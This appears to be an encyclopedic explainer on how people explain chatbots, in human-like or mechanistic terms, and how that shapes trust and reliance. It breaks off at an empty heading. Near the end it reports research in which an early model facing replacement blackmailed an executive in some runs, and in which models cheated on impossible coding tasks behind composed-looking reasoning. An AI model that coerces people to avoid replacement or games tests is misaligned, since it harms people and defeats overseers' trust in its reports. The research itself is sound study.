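# How people explain what happens inside AI chatbots: human-like and mechanistic accounts, and their effects on trust, reliance and disappointment

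## What a mental model of a chatbot is

A mental model of a chatbot is a person's working idea of how the program operates, used to explain what it has done and predict what it will do next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most users do not know the engineering but still form ideas about how chatbots work. Some think of the system in human-like terms, as something that thinks, wants or understands, while others think of it in mechanistic terms, as something that calculates, predicts or looks things up. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study both kinds of ideas, mainly because they may affect how much people trust a chatbot and what they do with its answers.

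In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions a chatbot had invented. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) recounts that courts have since issued orders on disclosing and certifying the use of AI. Two people who read about the case, Ruth and Omar, might explain the error differently. Ruth thinks the chatbot could not find a real decision, did not want to admit it, and bluffed. Omar thinks the chatbot strings likely words together, and that an invented citation consists of the same sort of words as a real one.

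Their accounts lead them to expect different things from the chatbot's next answer. Ruth would ask it whether the decision is real, expecting it to admit the invention and be more careful afterwards. Omar would expect the reply to be another string of likely words, which may well confirm the invention, so he would look the decision up in a legal database. One of the lawyers in *Mata* did ask, and the chatbot answered that the case was real. Omar's account predicts this better, but it can mislead him too. A citation is far more likely to be genuine if the chatbot fetches the decision from a database before answering, and "it strings likely words together" gives him no reason to expect that.

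### Mental models and folk theories

Two 1983 books, both called *Mental Models*, popularized the term "mental model". In one of them, about reasoning in general, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that the mind builds models from perception, memory, imagination and language, whereas most of his colleagues assumed that people reason by the laws of logic. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, compares such a model to a sketch or an architect's blueprint, which keeps the structure of a thing and leaves out most of its detail. Each model stands for one possibility, so problems with many possibilities are harder, and people tend to overlook some of them. An earlier source of the idea is Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who proposed in 1943 that the mind uses "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events.

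The other book is a collection by several researchers, and its opening chapter is more relevant to chatbots. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) distinguishes the device a person uses, the accurate account of it that engineers and teachers devise, the mental model in the user's head, and the scientist's model of that mental model. Any study of what chatbot users believe produces the last of these, which can be inaccurate, as can the users' own models of the chatbot.

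Norman watched people do arithmetic on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One woman refused to use the memory for fear of erasing it, and wrote her partial results on paper. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget parts of them, confuse similar devices, and keep "superstitious" habits because they take little effort. Such models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)", he wrote, but they must work. The extra presses of CLEAR worked because they were safe on every calculator, so people did not have to remember how the machines differed.

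Chatbot users' mental models are similarly untidy. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, gave 16 regular users four search tasks on four chatbot interfaces and interviewed them about what they thought was happening. Most of the participants' models were too abstract to explain any single result. Some people pictured the chatbot's source of information as both a loose mass of text and an orderly database. The participants were well-educated people from the researchers' own network, many of them in design or computer science, so there is little reason to think the general public has a clearer picture.

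A folk theory is an informal explanation of a technology that its users build and share without technical training. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018), a study of social media users, describes folk theories and mental models as closely related but distinct. It defines a mental model as a functional blueprint of how a system works, and a folk theory as a broader, less mechanistic set of guiding beliefs about the whole system. The two overlap in practice. For example, "Chatbots make things up when they don't know" is a folk theory, and it becomes part of Omar's mental model when he uses it to decide which answers to check.

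Folk theories can contradict one another for years and still guide what people do, according to *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021). DeVito imagines a closeted woman who believes that Facebook distributes posts by topic, and who tags hers so that her family will not see them. This works for a month, until Facebook makes a change she can't see. Chatbot users are in a similar position because companies often replace the underlying model, and a habit that suited the old one may not suit the new one.

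Folk theories can be mechanistic as well as human-like. Lin uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, regardless of the speaker's expertise. "Stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" began as arguments or analogies with a limited scope, and became folk theories when people repeated them as complete accounts of what an LLM is. "It's just autocomplete" sounds technical, but it can oversimplify as much as "it bluffed" does.

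### What happens inside a chatbot

A chatbot's software first splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From these tokens, the LLM, a network of billions of numerical settings called weights, computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling rule then picks one, usually with some randomness. The software adds that token to the sequence and runs the LLM again, so the answer grows one token at a time.

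Developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. They then train it further on sample answers and on human feedback, in which people judge which answers are better and developers adjust the weights to make such answers more likely. Lin stresses that this further training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a separate layer of politeness. Many current models also produce reasoning text before the final answer, and a product may show the user all of it, a summary or none.

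The model is one part of a larger product. When its output contains a request for a web search, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. Lin describes three separate places where memory is held. The weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot. The context holds the current conversation and anything the software has added to it. The company may also store notes about a user outside the model and insert them into later conversations. A chatbot that mentions last month's holiday plans is using these notes, and its weights have not changed.

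An older experiment that Lin cites shows how much the parts surrounding a model matter. GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "It predicts the next word" was true of every system in the comparison, including GeneGPT, so nobody could have used that description to predict which would do well.

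Researchers still lack a full account of how a model turns input tokens into output probabilities. They can inspect every weight and record every intermediate value, and they have matched some of those values to recognisable concepts. But they can explain only fragments of why a large model gives one answer to an ordinary question and not another. They do not know how closely the intermediate reasoning text follows the computation that determines the answer, since a model can write a neat argument for a result it reached in a different way. Outsiders often cannot tell which part of a product causes a behaviour. Because the weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 are public, people could establish that its refusals on political topics come partly from the weights and partly from filters in the official app. Lin notes that outsiders cannot make this distinction when a company keeps the weights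 private.

### Three stances

People have to choose a level at which to explain a chatbot. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave these levels their usual names in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of an opponent trying to predict a chess computer's next move.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as in "The answer stopped halfway because a server lost power."

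Someone taking the design stance predicts what a system will do from what each part is for, assuming the parts work. For example, they might say of a chatbot, "It will lose the start of this conversation because the text has grown too long for its context window."

A person who takes the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and goals, and predicts its behavior by asking what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. For example, a user might think, "It will agree with me because it wants me to be pleased."

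Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to assume that the machine would make the most rational move. He did not think this settled whether the computer really had beliefs. Attributing beliefs to it was a practical choice that a person could drop at will, for example when switching from playing against the machine to repairing it. Philosophers disagree about how far this approach justifies attributing beliefs to chatbots. But by Dennett's definition, a sentence such as "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" may express a belief about a mind or may only be a convenient way to predict the next reply.

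Dennett also noticed that when an intentional prediction fails, people first revise the information or goals they attributed to the system, and only later question whether it is rational at all. A rational assistant would not give a lawyer a citation that the other side can check in a minute, so Ruth adds a motive, the wish to hide ignorance, and keeps seeing the assistant as rational. Someone looking for a design explanation would ask which part of the system could have caught the error.

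### Words, features, trust and reliance

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human mental states, intentions and capacities to something that is not human. With chatbots it has two sources. Anthropomorphism by description is human-like wording about a system, as when an advertisement promises an assistant that "understands you". Anthropomorphism by design consists of human-like features that developers build in, such as a name, a voice or the word "I". Lin points to evidence that human-like wording in computer science papers has increased over the years and that news coverage amplifies it. Lin also points to evidence that interfaces and further training encourage chatbots to reply reassuringly in the first person. Either source can change without the other, so an experiment that rewrites a news story does not show what would happen if the chatbot stopped using "I".

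Trust and reliance also differ. Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the output, which they usually measure by how often people adopt the system's answer. Norman's calculator users distrusted their machines, or at least their own grasp of them, but kept using them, with extra key presses. Degachi and colleagues similarly found that participants worried a good deal about the chatbot's limits, real and imagined, and coped by combining it with ordinary web search. Reliance is appropriate when a person adopts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones, so more reliance is not better in itself, and even someone who trusts a chatbot very little can rely on it inappropriately.

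### ELIZA

The subject began with ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in English and was far simpler than any LLM (Weizenbaum, 1966). It scanned each sentence for keywords and, if it found one, applied a rule for that word. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program could match the pattern around "you" and "me", discard the opening words, swap the pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

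Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum noted that speakers supply this assumption themselves, along with the knowledge and insight they credit to the other side. The program had no such purpose, knowledge or insight. Both sources of anthropomorphism were already present. The program printed "I", and Weizenbaum reported that it performed best when he told people to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist.

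Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. The most famous reaction came from his secretary, who knew it was a program because she had watched him work on it for months. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Historians at the Eliza Archaeology project report in *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) that they have not been able to identify her, and that he tidied up the sample conversation in his paper before publishing it. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, some practising psychotherapists believed the program could automate talk therapy.

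In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote with alarm that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This was hard to reconcile with his paper of ten years earlier, which opened by claiming that a program's magic "crumbles away" once somebody explains its workings in plain language. Yet users' sense of intimacy persisted after he had explained how ELIZA worked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. These are anecdotes, mostly from one man who had become a critic of the field, and nobody measured how many users reacted this way or for how long.

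Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposes experiments that gradually worsen ELIZA's replies to see when people stop believing they are talking to a human. He also asks what people who know they are talking to a machine are "led to believe about the machine" by the conversation. He never ran the experiments or got past a draft outline of a companion paper about them, which survives in the MIT archives.

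## The case against describing chatbots in human terms

Some researchers want people to stop using words such as "understands", "reasons" and "hallucinates" about computer programs. They argue that these words mislead readers about what a program can do and who is responsible for its results. The complaint is fifty years old and was first made about AI researchers who were misleading themselves.

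### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers name the parts of a program to remember what each is for, but the names don't affect how the program runs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for choosing names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research should demonstrate. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes his warning that such a researcher may fool many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, so that the researcher would have to convince people that the program understands anything by showing them what it does.

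Mitchell applies the point to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare programs. Researchers tend to name these tests after the skills they hope to measure, and a good score then leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Mitchell was writing about the systems of 2021, which fell far short of the general abilities the tests were named after. Current systems do much more, but a test's name is still not evidence of what it measures.

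Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* came out in the same year as McDermott's article. He was mainly concerned with which jobs people would give to computers. He argued that some work, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, calls for human wisdom, and that people who had learned to see themselves as information-processing machines would hand it over to computers too readily.

The linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen combine the two concerns in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They quote McDermott at length but go further than he did. In their view, a chatbot cannot "make up" facts or make "mistakes", does not actually answer questions, and would not be intelligent even if it flawlessly performed a task that people associate with intelligence. McDermott left open the possibility that somebody could show that G0034 understands,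 so a person can follow his advice and still conclude that a modern chatbot understands. No test score would answer Bender and Inie's objection, because it depends on what they take the words to mean. They think that "told" and "lied" imply an intention to communicate, and that these programs have no such intention.

### The replacement vocabulary

In February 2026 Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender published a fuller version of the argument in the journal *First Monday*. They collected human-like wording from scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts and sorted it into eight categories. Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* gives examples of each category and the changes the paper recommends.

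| Category | Human-like wording | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer (something that thinks) | "artificial intelligence" | "probabilistic automation" |
| Product of cognition | "the model shows bias" | "the model reflects bias" |
| Emotion | "struggling", "caring" | leave it out |
| Communication | "answer" | "output" |
| Agent | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
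| Human role | "tutor", "assistant" | describe a tool that people use |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphor | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

The general method is to describe what people use a system for, and often what goes in and what comes out. Bender and Inie would therefore say that a model is "good for" a task rather than "good at" it, since "good at" implies a skill. The change to the biological metaphor does not quite follow this method, because it removes the reference to eating but also leaves out the people who chose the data. "The developers used the data to set the weights" would serve Bender and Inie's purpose better.

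Three sentences show what this kind of rewriting gains and loses.

"The chatbot knows the tax rules" treats the program as something that can know things. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, Mitchell recommends replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". Here that would give "The chatbot's output contained the correct tax rate", which claims only what somebody has checked, a single output. But readers would also take "knows" to mean that the chatbot would answer correctly if the question were reworded or asked again next week, and the replacement drops that claim. A writer could restore it by trying fifty wordings and reporting how many of the outputs were correct. This would take more work, but it would be more useful than "knows", and it is the sort of demonstration McDermott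 asked for.

"The AI tutor helped the pupils understand fractions" gives the program a human role and makes it the agent. The method changes this to "The pupils used a chatbot to practice fractions", which credits the pupils and no longer implies that the program does a teacher's job. The new sentence also drops the claim that the pupils understood fractions better afterwards, which somebody may have measured. "The pupils who used the chatbot scored higher on a fractions test" would restore that claim. The difference between a chatbot and a worksheet is harder to restore, because pupils "use" both, although a chatbot's next question can depend on the pupil's last mistake.

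"The AI agent deleted the files because it thought they were duplicates" describes a model connected to software that carries out the commands in its output. The sentence could be rewritten as "The program ran a delete command on files that its earlier output had labeled as duplicates." Readers of this version are more likely to ask who allowed the program to delete files without permission. However, it leaves out "because", which implies that the program would have left the files alone if they had looked different. Anyone trying to prevent another deletion needs to know whether that is true. A log can show the order of events, but testing the cause would require running the program again with different files.

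### From words to harm

The case for changing the vocabulary is a chain of claims, and most of them are open to experiment.

1. Human-like words suggest capacities. Researchers can test this by asking readers what they take a description to imply. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". Surveys of readers cannot show whether a system really has the capacity, which is a separate dispute.

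2. Readers infer more than the writer said. Inie, Zukerman and Bender warn of spillover, in which people who see a chatbot produce good prose assume that it can give good health advice too. An experimenter can test whether wording contributes to this by giving randomly chosen readers different descriptions of the same system, then asking about abilities that neither description mentions.

3. Trust rises, and reliance with it. Experiments can measure both. The evidence is mixed even among work by the critics themselves, since a 2024 experiment by Inie and colleagues found that human-like product descriptions did not in general win more trust. As Glessmer reports, the 2026 paper also cites a finding that how human-like an "AI agent" appears predicts adoption better than trust does. If so, reliance might grow without trust, though a system's appearance is a matter of design and not of how people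 describe it.

4. Harm follows. Experiments can test mild forms of this, such as whether people accept more wrong answers, but nobody can ethically test the serious ones. Bender and Inie point to cases of delusion among chatbot users, and to an association between frequent romantic exchanges with chatbots and depression. The association does not show which came first. These users were also talking to programs that call themselves "I", so the cases say more about anthropomorphism by design than about the wording of news stories.

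5. Responsibility shifts from companies to "the AI". Experimenters can test whether readers blame a company less after reading "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" than after reading "the company's product output dangerous advice". How judges and legislators respond is a question for the legal record. How much responsibility a company ought to bear is a moral question, which no experiment can answer.

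Bender and Inie also rely on a 2025 finding that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. They believe that more accurate language would teach people about the technology and help them make informed choices, but the finding does not show that different vocabulary would increase knowledge.

### Double meanings

Many AI terms have both a narrow technical definition and a related everyday meaning, which is a form of polysemy. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that researchers and companies benefit from having both meanings, because the everyday one impresses the public and they can retreat to the technical one when a critic objects. They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight".

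One of their examples is the word "agent". In everyday use, an agent is someone who has aims, makes choices and may be to blame. In technical use, it can be any program that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agentic" system is a model running in a loop that calls other software until some condition stops it. Google describes AI agents in the everyday sense, as software that pursues goals and shows "reasoning, planning, and memory". The word "reasoning" is similarly ambiguous. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" popularized a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning.

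"Hallucination" has changed its meaning within computer science. LaCroix and colleagues trace it to a 1982 technical report on summarizing texts, where it meant a completely wrong analysis that the program presented with no sign of error. In image processing in the 1980s and 1990s, it had a positive sense and meant a detail the program added that was literally false but sometimes useful. It now usually means a false or invented output. LaCroix and colleagues object to the term because a hallucination is a kind of perception and an LLM does not perceive anything.

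They call the practice strategic even when the speaker sincerely means the technical sense, because its effects are foreseeable and because publishers, investors and the press reward it. They therefore hold researchers responsible for predictable misunderstandings, even if the researchers add quotation marks or a footnote.

Their evidence consists of examples, which show that both meanings are in use but not how readers interpret the terms or how often experts make the retreat. The retreat is not always evasive, since sciences routinely give everyday words a precise meaning. LaCroix and colleagues accept this, but reply that some words are too dangerous to borrow. They cite evolutionary theory's use of "fitness", a word whose everyday meaning helped people justify cruel social policies.

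Critics also object to the name of the whole field. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a grant proposal, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was a marketing term from the start. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, preferred "complex information processing". The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks this name would have left "many fewer myths to contend with", though that is a guess (2025 blog post, quoted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, 2026). Bender also objects that the term lumps together programs for folding proteins, playing chess and translating text, which creates the illusion of one flexible machine. This is a fair complaint about the umbrella term but a weaker one about chatbots, because a single LLM can now translate, write code and describe pictures.

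### Accountability in law and policy

The consequences may be greatest when human-like wording gets into legislation. Some legal texts already refer to tools that "make" consequential decisions, according to *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings. A sentence such as "AI makes a decision" merges two events, the program producing an output and a person or institution acting on it. It also hides earlier human choices, such as the developer's selection of training data and objective, or the score someone set as the threshold for a fraud alert.

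Brookings recommends that statutes use "detect", "classify", "score" or "rank" for what systems do, and reserve "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. A rule could replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement that a particular contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm from a particular developer, trained on specified data and with defined thresholds. This would give inspectors something to check and identify whom to investigate if the system matches the wrong person. A procurement contract is likewise easier to enforce if it sets out the image conditions and tolerable error rate than if it asks for a system that can "see an apple".

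Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, add a political argument in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*. They say that talking about these systems as if they were human lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline defended itself by arguing, in effect, that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Many American state laws, as Brookings notes, already name who must test, disclose and monitor, and imprecise verbs do less harm in such laws. Brookings expects precise wording to improve results only "at the margin".

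### Objections and replies

Many of the replacements are clumsy. In June 2026 Bender and Inie published a guide to everyday usage in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. It suggests replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", a phrase few people are likely to adopt. Bender and Inie concede that the new wording may feel awkward at first, but argue that people learn how to speak from one another, so odd wording becomes normal if people keep using it. The 2026 paper adds that even in a scientific article with established terms, a better term makes the claims clearer and more realistic. These replies work best for short substitutions, such as "output" for "answer" and "transcription" for "speech recognition", and nobody has shown that the longer ones can catch on.

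A more serious objection is that people describe all kinds of things in human terms. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, points out that we do this with pets, appliances and the weather, and asks whether we are "really fooled". Someone who says the car doesn't want to start is not claiming that the car has desires. Downes also sees little difference between "good at" and "good for".

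The critics reply that chatbots are a special case because their users are already inclined to believe that someone is there. Chatbots, unlike cars, produce sentences, and Bender and Inie argue that people cannot help looking for meaning in a language they know, especially when developers have made the program say "I". The ELIZA users who wanted privacy with a program are an early example. LaCroix and colleagues add that human-like jargon did less harm when it stayed among specialists who knew its limits, whereas now the public hears it too. These arguments make it plausible that human-like words mislead people more about chatbots than about cars. They also suggest that the conversation itself may mislead people more than such descriptions do, in which case more careful wording in newspapers would make little difference.

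Some of the replacements are themselves inaccurate. LaCroix and colleagues provide a table of literal descriptions to use in place of AI jargon. They replace "hallucination" with "output divergence from training distribution", meaning output unlike the text the model was trained on. Yet elsewhere in the paper they explain that a model produces a fictitious citation because that sequence of words is statistically likely given its training. An invented court decision is convincing because it resembles the training text. Under "introspection", they state that a model has no access to its own internal states, which is one side of an open scientific question. They also discuss experiments that define introspection as a model reporting on its own behavior more accurately than another model can. The word "tool" is not neutral either, and Glessmer prefers "AI products" as a reminder that companies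 sell them for profit.

LaCroix and colleagues present their table as an aid to communication, not a set of rules, and accept that specialists may need their shorthand. They can correct a wrong entry without giving up the project. Inie, Zukerman and Bender's method provides a better defense because it describes uses, inputs and outputs and mostly avoids theories about what happens in between. "The chatbot output a citation to a decision that does not exist" is true whatever researchers discover about how LLMs work. "Hallucination" and "divergence from training distribution" go wrong by also trying to explain the error.

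## The case for describing chatbots in human terms

Other researchers defend words such as "believes" and "wants" for computer programs, because these words often predict what a complex program will do when nobody can work that out from its parts. Some go further and hold that the words are literally true of certain machines. John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, set out this defense only three years after McDermott's attack on wishful mnemonics.

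### Predicting machines by their beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed two tests for applying a mental word to a machine. The word is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. By these tests, it is legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but not very useful, because the mechanism is simple enough to explain directly. Mental words are most useful for machines whose structure people know only in part, which is true of chatbots.

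McCarthy also considered the hardest case for his view, a program whose complete code is available. In principle, anyone could predict its behavior by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs. He replied that the simulation might be a billion times too slow, that people usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and that no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about its behavior. Describing a program as having beliefs also helps with repairs. A programmer can reason that a booking program falsely believes a customer wants to go to Boston, then read only the part of the code that holds this information.

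He preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, with conservative criteria for each, so a program could be said to "know" the timetable without being said to "care" whether the passenger arrives. A writer who follows this rule avoids implying further human qualities, the spillover that Inie, Zukerman and Bender warn about, though readers may still infer them.

Dennett's intentional stance is a method for making such predictions, described most fully in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), reprinted in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. The predictor attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have given its situation, and the desires it ought to have given its purpose. Dennett considered the objection that this works for anything, even a lectern, which would stay put if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. He answered that attributing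 beliefs to the lectern tells us nothing new, whereas the method gives predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we could not practically get otherwise.

He also imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern in the world if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. Only someone who thinks about what the broker wants can see that pattern.

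### A worked prediction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many days February had in 1900. It answers 28, which is correct because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The user replies irritably that 1900 is divisible by four, so the answer must be 29. The chatbot could keep its answer and explain the rule, or apologize and change its answer.

Someone who thinks "it tends to please people" can use Dennett's method. The chatbot wants to please the user and now knows that the user thinks the answer is 29. Agreeing is the easiest way to please, so it will probably apologize and say 29. By the same assumption, if the user says that a colleague thinks the answer is 29 and is surely wrong, the chatbot should say 28. It should also praise a weak poem if its author seems proud of it. The assumption also suggests that the user can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation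 and asking the question without revealing a preferred answer. If the chatbot keeps to 28 through several rounds of complaint, the assumption is wrong, at least for this chatbot.

Someone who knows only that the chatbot computes a probability for each next token has much less to go on. Both "You're right" and "Actually" are plausible ways to begin the reply, and the theory does not say which is likelier. Suppose this person had the weights and a powerful computer. Writing *c* for the conversation so far and *w₁*, *w₂*, ... *wₙ* for the tokens of one possible reply, the probability of that reply is

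P(reply) = P(*w₁* | *c*) × P(*w₂* | *c*, *w₁*) × ... × P(*wₙ* | *c*, *w₁*, ... *wₙ₋₁*).

The probability that the chatbot gives way is the sum of this quantity over every reply in which it does so. Nobody can list all those replies, but it is easy to run the model a hundred times and count them. The count would give a good estimate for this one conversation, but it comes from watching the chatbot and by itself implies nothing about the poem. The person counting must also decide which replies give way. "My mistake", "Good catch" and "You're right" share almost no tokens, so the counter has to sort them by what they assert, much as the Martians would have to sort finger movements by which order they place.

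Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make this complaint more generally in *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical reply to blanket denials that LLMs have mental states. They point out that "it's just predicting the next token" can explain any output after the fact, so it predicts almost nothing in advance. By contrast, if a model solves one puzzle about a character's false belief, the hypothesis that it can reason about other minds predicts success on similar puzzles. Skeptics may predict that the model will fail if a detail changes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns, and that next-token prediction is compatible with both.

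A critic could fairly say that the leap-year example compares a good human-like account with a poor mechanistic one. The people whose feedback shapes a chatbot may rate an answer more highly if it agrees with them, and a user who knows this could also predict the apology without supposing that the chatbot wants anything. So "it tends to please people" is more useful than "it predicts the next word", but not necessarily more useful than a mechanistic account that includes the training. The human-like account may even mislead users. People who like to please will often be frank if a friend asks them to be, so a user may expect the same request to work on a chatbot, but that would need to be tested.

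Researchers call the tendency sycophancy, and they can measure it from behavior alone, without settling what the chatbot intends.

### Chatbots as role players

Another defense applies mental words to a character that the model plays. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain that a company places text describing a helpful assistant before each conversation. The model continues this text as such an assistant would, much as it might continue a play. On their account, "it believes" and "it wants" describe the character, and the model has no beliefs or goals of its own.

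The character a chatbot plays is less settled than an actor's part. When a person plays 20 questions, they choose an object and stick to it. A chatbot may instead give answers that fit its earlier ones without having chosen an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They note that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in text the user does not see. Many current models produce such text, so regenerating the reply may not change the object they name.

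The role-play account also gives users a way to tell different types of false statements apart. If a chatbot is making something up, regenerating the answer will produce many different answers. If it is role-playing an honest person with outdated information, it will give the same wrong answer each time. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may keep naming France as champions. If it is role-playing a deceiver, its answers may be consistent within one conversation but change with what the listener knows, just as a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who does not know it. In the *Mata* case, Ruth thought the chatbot was bluffing. She could have regenerated its answer several times, and if the citation changed each time, invention would have been a better explanation than a fixed false belief.

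Shanahan and colleagues deny that any conscious being with its own agenda lies behind the character. They describe models that have not had the further training companies now give them, and they say this training may blur the line between the model and its character. They also warn against taking too much comfort from the word "role-play", because a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do as much damage playing a thief as a real thief can.

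In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) writes that it is perfectly natural to say ChatGPT "thinks" a colleague wrote some paper, and much easier than describing what its weights predispose it to output. He had earlier written that an LLM on its own does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences, but he rejects some readers' conclusion that chatbots cannot have beliefs. He is cautious about using "belief" in its full sense, which he ties to creatures that can go and find things out. A simple chatbot cannot go and look whether a pot is full of water. He thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add images, web search, the ability to run code and finally robot bodies. Many current chatbots already have several of these, so they are closer to having beliefs in the full sense than the simple chatbot in his example.

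### Evidence from inside the models

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have turned the role-play idea into a theory of how training shapes a chatbot. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this view, developers should predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would have written it.

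When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, the models began to express wishes to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona account explains these otherwise puzzling results. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

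They also cite experiments that found patterns of internal activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. Strengthening the sycophancy pattern made the model more sycophantic. The phrase "it tends to please people" may therefore literally describe something inside the model that researchers can measure and alter.

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, which gave them a pattern for each emotion. When a user mentioned having taken Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the researchers raised the stated dose towards a dangerous level. In another test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and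 had learned of an executive's affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely did. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the early version's rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The "desperate" pattern also made cheating on impossible programming tasks more common, sometimes while the model's written reasoning looked composed, so someone reading only the text could have missed the cause.

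McDermott would have asked what the name "desperate" adds, since the researchers could have run the same experiment on a pattern named G0034. The name helps predict when the pattern will be active. The researchers derived the pattern from stories about desperate characters, and it then became active in new situations that would make a person desperate, such as repeated failure with time running out. But the name can also mislead, because a person's desperation usually lasts for a while, whereas these patterns mostly reflect whatever emotion matters to the text at that point, including the emotions of other characters. For example, the executive's desperate emails activated the pattern before the assistant had written anything.

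Anthropic says it draws no conclusion about whether the model feels anything. Marks and colleagues say that their theory is about the Assistant character, and that attributing beliefs or goals to the underlying model is more doubtful. They are also unsure how completely the character explains a chatbot's behavior, and whether the model has goals beyond the character's.

### When beliefs change with the prompt

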